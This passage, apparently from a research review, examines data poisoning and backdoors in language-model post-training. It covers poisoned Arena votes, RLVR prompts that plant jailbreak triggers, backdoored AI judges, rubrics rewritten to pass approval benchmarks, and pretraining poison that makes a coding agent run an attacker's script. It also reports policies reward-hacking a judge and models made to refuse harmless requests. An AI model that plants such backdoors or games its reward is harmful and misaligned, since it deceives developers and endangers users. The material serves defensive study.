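A secret trigger would probably survive all of this, because testers would find it only if they happened to type it. Rando and Tramèr's attack on the reward model worked with seven different triggers, from a single dollar sign to "SuperGodModeActivated", so testers have no short list to try. Even changes that every user can see may get through, as OpenAI's sycophantic update did. OpenAI has since said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat such problems as reasons to block a launch.

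### Where production gives attackers more access

The experiments also leave out features of production that make an attack easier. Nvidia's multi-label checks cover the data it collected itself, but it also trained the 235-billion-parameter reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* on public votes from Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, compare two anonymous models' answers and choose the better one. An Arena visitor therefore both writes the prompt and supplies the label, as Rando and Tramèr's attacker does. Nvidia then ran reinforcement learning on the same prompts it had used to train the reward model, which matches Rando and Tramèr's other main assumption.

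Reusing public data can also carry one attack into several models. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) adopted the same mixture of data, including the Arena votes. The reward model for image generation learned from about 5 million votes collected between April 2025 and June 2026. Its developers filtered out careless voters and low-quality prompts, but an attacker can vote carefully on everything except the triggered prompts.

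Outside vendors also widen access. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions worked on *HelpSteer3-Preference* through two vendors. The same paper notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire human specialists, directly or through vendors. A single dishonest worker's labels are subject to the majority votes described above, but someone inside a vendor who can assign tasks or change finished files could avoid those votes.

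In the DPO experiment by Wu and colleagues, a dataset with 10% poisoned pairs still improved the model's score on a helpfulness benchmark. A developer who compared public datasets by their effect on such a benchmark could therefore choose this one without noticing a problem.

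## Does poisoned human preference data matter when rewards come from AI judges and checkable answers?

Corrupted comparisons can affect only the parts of training that use them. Since 2024, developers have moved much of post-training to rewards that don't need a person to judge each answer, so experiments on human preference data now describe a smaller part of the pipeline. The newer rewards also have weaknesses, and an attacker can exploit some of these weaknesses through the same kind of public dataset.

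### Where human comparisons remain

With AI feedback, a language model called a judge scores or compares responses in place of a person. The judge often follows a rubric, a written list of criteria. *ARES* (2026) describes a version in which the judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and training uses the combined result as the reward.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a program that compares a final answer with a reference answer or runs generated code against tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, traces the term to Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, and its popularity to DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. Olmo 3, an open model from November 2025, went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR.

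RLVR usually relies on GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt, reinforces those that score above the group's average, and discourages those below it. If every response in a group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group.

Developers still train reward models on human comparisons for requests that have no checkable answer. Nvidia did so with Arena votes for Nemotron 3 Nano in 2025 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 in 2026. Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish how much of their training depends on human comparisons.

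Developers also use human comparisons to check AI judges. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports that they assess a judge mainly by its agreement with human judgments on benchmarks. Poisoning these benchmarks probably does less harm than poisoning training data, because flipping 1% of a benchmark's labels can change a judge's measured agreement by at most one percentage point.

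### Is RLVR immune because it uses no preference labels?

In an appendix, Sanderson and colleagues say they left GRPO out of their experiments because it is essentially robust to preference poisoning "by construction", since a rule-based reward needs no outside preference labels. They name one exception, *Hail to the Thief* (2025), which poisoned GRPO in a decentralised set-up where untrusted machines generate the responses.

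Within those limits the argument is sound, but the protection comes from the rule-based reward, not GRPO. Nvidia used GRPO to train Nemotron-Cascade against a reward model learned from preference data, and that setup is as vulnerable to poisoned comparisons as PPO. RLVR also uses prompts, reference answers and tests from outside sources, which an attacker can tamper with.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, planted a jailbreak backdoor by adding prompts with correct reference answers to the training set, without changing the checker. The checker grades only the answer to the task, so harmful text elsewhere in a response doesn't lower the reward.

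Five models were trained with GRPO on 8,000 mathematics problems, 13,000 science questions or 10,000 programming tasks, with 200 poisoned prompts added each time, about 2% of the data. The table shows how often each model gave harmful answers to requests containing the trigger in the mathematics runs.

| Model | Before training | After clean training | After poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 12.1% | 13.5% | 74.4% |
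| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.9% | 15.6% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.1% | 11.2% | 64.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.6% | 25.7% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 75.7% |

The science and programming runs gave similar results, between 60% and 76%. The average rise across all runs was about 55 percentage points, less than the 73% in the paper's abstract. The poisoned models solved mathematics problems about as well as the cleanly trained ones, and without the trigger their safety scores differed by less than a point.

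Guo and colleagues also varied the amount of clean data and found that the same number of poisoned prompts worked about equally well. This is partly because each run lasted five epochs with eight responses per prompt, so 200 poisoned prompts always produced 8,000 responses, however many clean prompts there were. A developer who fixed the number of training steps instead would sample the poisoned prompts less often as the dataset grew, which should weaken the attack.

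Exploration was also a much smaller obstacle for this attack than for Rando and Tramèr's, because the models already gave harmful answers to 9% to 25% of triggered requests before training. If they responded to the poisoned training prompts as they did to the test prompts, they would have produced roughly 150 to 400 harmful responses in the first epoch for GRPO to reinforce. A model that complied once in 10,000 tries would have produced about 0.2 on average.

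The choice of prompts also mattered. Guo and colleagues used other open models to select them, and when they left out one selection step, the attack's success rate on JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, fell from 59% to 9%. So 200 arbitrary prompts would probably not have been enough. The triggers are also long instructions instead of a short phrase, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this makes them easier to detect. The method currently works only for jailbreaks.

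In the same paper, SFT was the easiest stage to backdoor and RLHF the hardest. About 50 poisoned examples in SFT matched the effect of the RLVR attack. However, the RLVR backdoor generalised better to tests unlike the training data. On Qwen2.5 3B with 200 poisoned examples, it succeeded on 81.9% of tests involving software agents and risky code, compared with 38.9% for the SFT backdoor. The defences tested after training reduced the RLVR backdoor's success by only about 10% on average. The paper did not test scoring every RLVR response for safety during training, a more obvious remedy that would penalise the harmful text the task checker overlooks.

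### Why random reward errors are a poor stand-in for an attacker

Other researchers have tested how well RLVR copes with wrong rewards when there is no attacker. Lv and colleagues, in an experiment reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, trained Qwen2.5 7B with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% under clean rewards.

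A short calculation shows why so much random error can be tolerable. Let $\rho^+$ be the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer and $\rho^-$ the chance that it rejects a right one. If these errors are independent of everything else about the response, a right answer earns more than a wrong one by an average of

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

With 40% of rewards flipped, $J$ is 0.2, so the signal is a fifth as strong but still favours right answers. At 50% the signal vanishes, and Lv and colleagues' model learned nothing. The formula doesn't fully predict when training fails, because Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%, where $J$ is still 0.4.

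Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the optimistic reading. They argue that randomly flipping rewards is the wrong way to model errors by practical checkers, which are fixed rules and make the same mistake every time. They also re-examined an earlier dataset whose reference answers were supposedly all wrong and found that 16.4% were right. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only the wrong answers. Its accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after clean training, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on other mathematics tests. This was no better than rewarding the model only for formatting its answer correctly.

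The two sides' results are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Zhu and Kang's models lost a little over 3 points on MATH-500 when half the answers were wrong, similar to the 3.8 points lost in Lv and colleagues' experiment when 40% were wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also found little harm in most settings when up to 30% of the answers were wrong, although some models got worse at 50% and above. *Noisy Data is Destructive* is more persuasive about real mistakes. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Models of 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate when trained on the corrected version.

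In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) showed that the kind of checker error matters more than the number of errors. They trained small models on simple arithmetic, adding specific faults to a perfect checker. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly delayed learning. Rejecting right answers in a particular format also mostly delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid that format.

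Rules that accepted wrong answers did more damage. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", the model began to write code-like text with made-up results, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a perfect checker. When the keyword was "Certainly", the model just opened its answers with that word, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The damage followed the product of how often the model used the keyword before training and how much more reward responses with the keyword earned. When the faulty rule applied only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

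An attacker's errors differ from random ones because they all reward the same behaviour. Random flips on 2% of prompts would reduce $J$ only from 1 to 0.96, which nobody would notice in the trained model, yet Guo and colleagues implanted a backdoor by poisoning a similar share. The checker in their attack graded the tasks correctly, so the reward had no errors by the usual measure. A study showing that RLVR tolerates 40% random flips therefore doesn't show that it would withstand a deliberate attack.

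### One judge instead of many annotators

With AI feedback, an attacker could target the judge model's training data, weights or rubric instead of human annotators. A dishonest annotator affects only the comparisons they label, and honest colleagues can outvote them. A judge model may label the whole dataset, so a single fault in it can recur in thousands of comparisons and in every policy trained on its labels.

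*BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the first two routes. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B to grade answers from 1 to 5 and planted a trigger that earned a high grade. Poisoning 1% of the judge's training data, roughly 1,000 examples, tripled the attacker's score. An attacker who could only place poisoned text on the web raised the score by about 20%, while one who controlled the data, the labels and the choice of examples raised it from 1.5 to 4.9. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of such attacks, describes *BadJudge* as the first formal study of backdoors in judges.

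They also backdoored a model that screens prompts for toxic content. With 10% of its training data poisoned, it passed toxic prompts as safe 83% or 89% of the time (the paper gives both figures). Averaging the weights of judges trained for different grading formats reduced the grading backdoor's success rate to near zero without harming normal grading. This is encouraging for developers who average the weights of several reward models, although a judge that grades finished answers differs from a reward model that a policy is optimized against in reinforcement learning.

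In most of these experiments the trigger was in the response, because the attacker wanted the judge to give the attacker's own model a high grade. To corrupt a policy trained on the judge's grades, the trigger would have to appear in the policy's own responses. A policy would almost never write a rare code word by chance, so that backdoor would probably stay inactive. A trigger based on style or sentence structure, which Tong and colleagues also tested, could appear often enough for training to reinforce it. Triggers in the prompt work on judges too, but the attacker's prompts would have to be used again during reinforcement learning, as they are in Rando and Tramèr's attack.

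Training can lead policies to exploit flaws in judges that nobody planted. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a judge tended to approve responses that opened like a chain of reasoning. After training against that judge, 94% of the policy's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. These failures are easy to see, but a planted flaw that gave a smaller advantage to sensible-looking responses would be harder to spot.

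The rubric is the easiest of the three targets for an insider to change, since it is ordinary text. Ding and colleagues rewrote rubrics so that a judge, Qwen3-14B, kept its accuracy on the benchmark used to approve the rubric but lost accuracy on other data. The table shows the judge's agreement with human preferences before and after the rewrite.

| Test pair | Benchmark, before and after | Other data, before and after |
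|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (Ultra-Real) | 72.8% / 73.2% | 61.9% / 52.4% |
| Helpfulness (Ultra-Creative) | 72.8% / 72.1% | 59.1% / 54.5% |
| Harmlessness (SafeRLHF-RMB) | 68.6% / 70.6% | 82.6% / 54.7% |
| Harmlessness (Anthropic-SafeRLHF) | 67.4% / 69.1% | 69.8% / 62.7% |

Human reviewers might not notice the problem by reading the rubrics, because in blind comparisons they tended to prefer the rewritten versions to the originals. Llama 3 8B models trained with DPO on labels from the rewritten rubrics won only about 40% to 42% of comparisons on the target data against models trained on labels from the original rubrics.

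In the worst case, a majority vote of three judges reduced the loss of accuracy only from 27.9 points to 25.7. All three judges followed the same rubric, so they tended to make the same mistakes. Judges may vote alike even without a shared fault. According to Gupta and Joshi, nine frontier models used as judges amount to about two independent votes. Three AI judges therefore don't give a developer the same protection as having three people label each comparison.

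To rewrite the rubric, the attacker needs samples of the target data with known preferences. The rewritten rubrics also contain no trigger. In Ding and colleagues' examples, the resulting models gave overly short answers or refused harmless requests, which ordinary users would notice. A rubric that favoured harmful answers only when a certain phrase appeared would be closer to a backdoor, but a reviewer could see that instruction in the rubric.

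### Do checkable rewards remove an earlier backdoor?

In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, clean preference training suppressed a jailbreak backdoor planted during SFT, apparently because it taught the model to refuse harmful requests. A reward for completing tasks doesn't teach refusal. *Malice in Agentland* trained a poisoned customer-service agent for one epoch with GRPO on 200 clean tasks. The agent's task success rate rose from 35.4% to 44.6%, while the backdoor's stayed at 99.7%. The malicious action didn't stop the agent from finishing the task, so the reward didn't penalize it.

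*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* follows a backdoor through a longer pipeline modelled on the Olmo 3 recipe. Only the pretraining data was poisoned, and the poison made an agent that writes terminal commands run an attacker's script.

| Stage | Data | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% poisoned | One epoch |
| SFT | About 135,000 examples, half of them on terminal commands, plus about 15,000 safe answers from HH-RLHF | Five epochs |
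| DPO | 9,369 safety comparisons from HH-RLHF | Three epochs, β = 0.2 |
| RLVR | 200 command-line tasks with checkable results | GRPO for ten epochs, 16 responses per prompt, KL weight 0.02 |

One trigger was a rare string hidden in text that the agent reads. The other was a file path containing a company's name, which could occur on that company's computers without the attacker's help. The next table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three pretraining runs.

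| Trigger | Measure | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | Success in a single attempt | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| File path | At least one success in 32 attempts | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | Success in a single attempt | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Rare string | At least one success in 32 attempts | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

DPO and RLVR left the file-path backdoor as strong as before, and the single-attempt figures show that the 32-attempt measure did not miss a large decline. After RLVR, the backdoor's success rate over 32 attempts rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Results varied a lot between runs, ranging from 24% to 84% at 1.7 billion parameters. With the paper's other way of writing the poisoned documents, the success rate at 4 billion parameters was only 3.2%.

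The clean training was also fairly light. According to the published settings, DPO made about 220 updates to the model, and RLVR used only about 60 batches of prompts, with four passes over each. Longer training on a wider range of tasks might have weakened the backdoor more. RLVR still changed the model enough to improve the agent's command-line accuracy considerably, but it left the backdoor intact.

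### Which lessons from the preference experiments still apply?

The exploration barrier carries over best to AI judges and checkable answers. Egashira and colleagues found that a flaw in a checker does damage only if the model already shows the exploitable behaviour some of the time. The same condition seems to decide whether a poisoned reward model corrupts a PPO policy. It also fits the success of Guo and colleagues' attack, since their models sometimes complied with triggered requests from the start. A developer could therefore estimate the risk by sampling many responses from the starting model, whichever kind of reward is used in training.

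The reference model matters mainly as a starting point, because the KL penalty in RLVR is often weak or absent. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which argues that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards, used no effective KL penalty in its GRPO runs with rubrics. Even the penalty in the agent experiment would be weak. If its weight of 0.02 acts like β, a behaviour that starts at a probability of 0.01% becomes as common as the alternative once it earns about 0.18 more reward than the alternative does. A correct answer typically earns a full point.

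Interactions between training stages probably matter more than before. Training on clean safety comparisons can suppress a jailbreak backdoor, although Sanderson and colleagues argue that this deactivates the backdoor without removing it. Training on rewards for finishing tasks seems to leave existing backdoors fully working. Olmo 3 went through preference training before RLVR, so with that order, a backdoor planted in the RLVR data would enter after the stage most likely to suppress it. A final round of safety training might help against jailbreak backdoors, but the agent experiment suggests that it would do little against backdoors that affect other behaviour.

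The published poison rates of 0.5%, 4% and 5% are shares of a comparison dataset, so they don't apply to RLVR, which uses no comparisons. The number of triggered responses sampled during training is a better guide for RLVR. The debate over whether DPO is more fragile than PPO is also irrelevant to RLVR, but it still matters when an AI judge produces the comparisons for DPO.

Poisoned human comparisons remain a threat wherever a reward model trained on them scores the answers. No program can check whether a reply to someone who wants to use a neighbour's wifi is appropriate, so adding mathematics and programming tasks to the training run does not counteract a poisoned reward model on such prompts. Adding these tasks could reduce the number of such prompts, though, giving the policy fewer chances to learn the backdoor.
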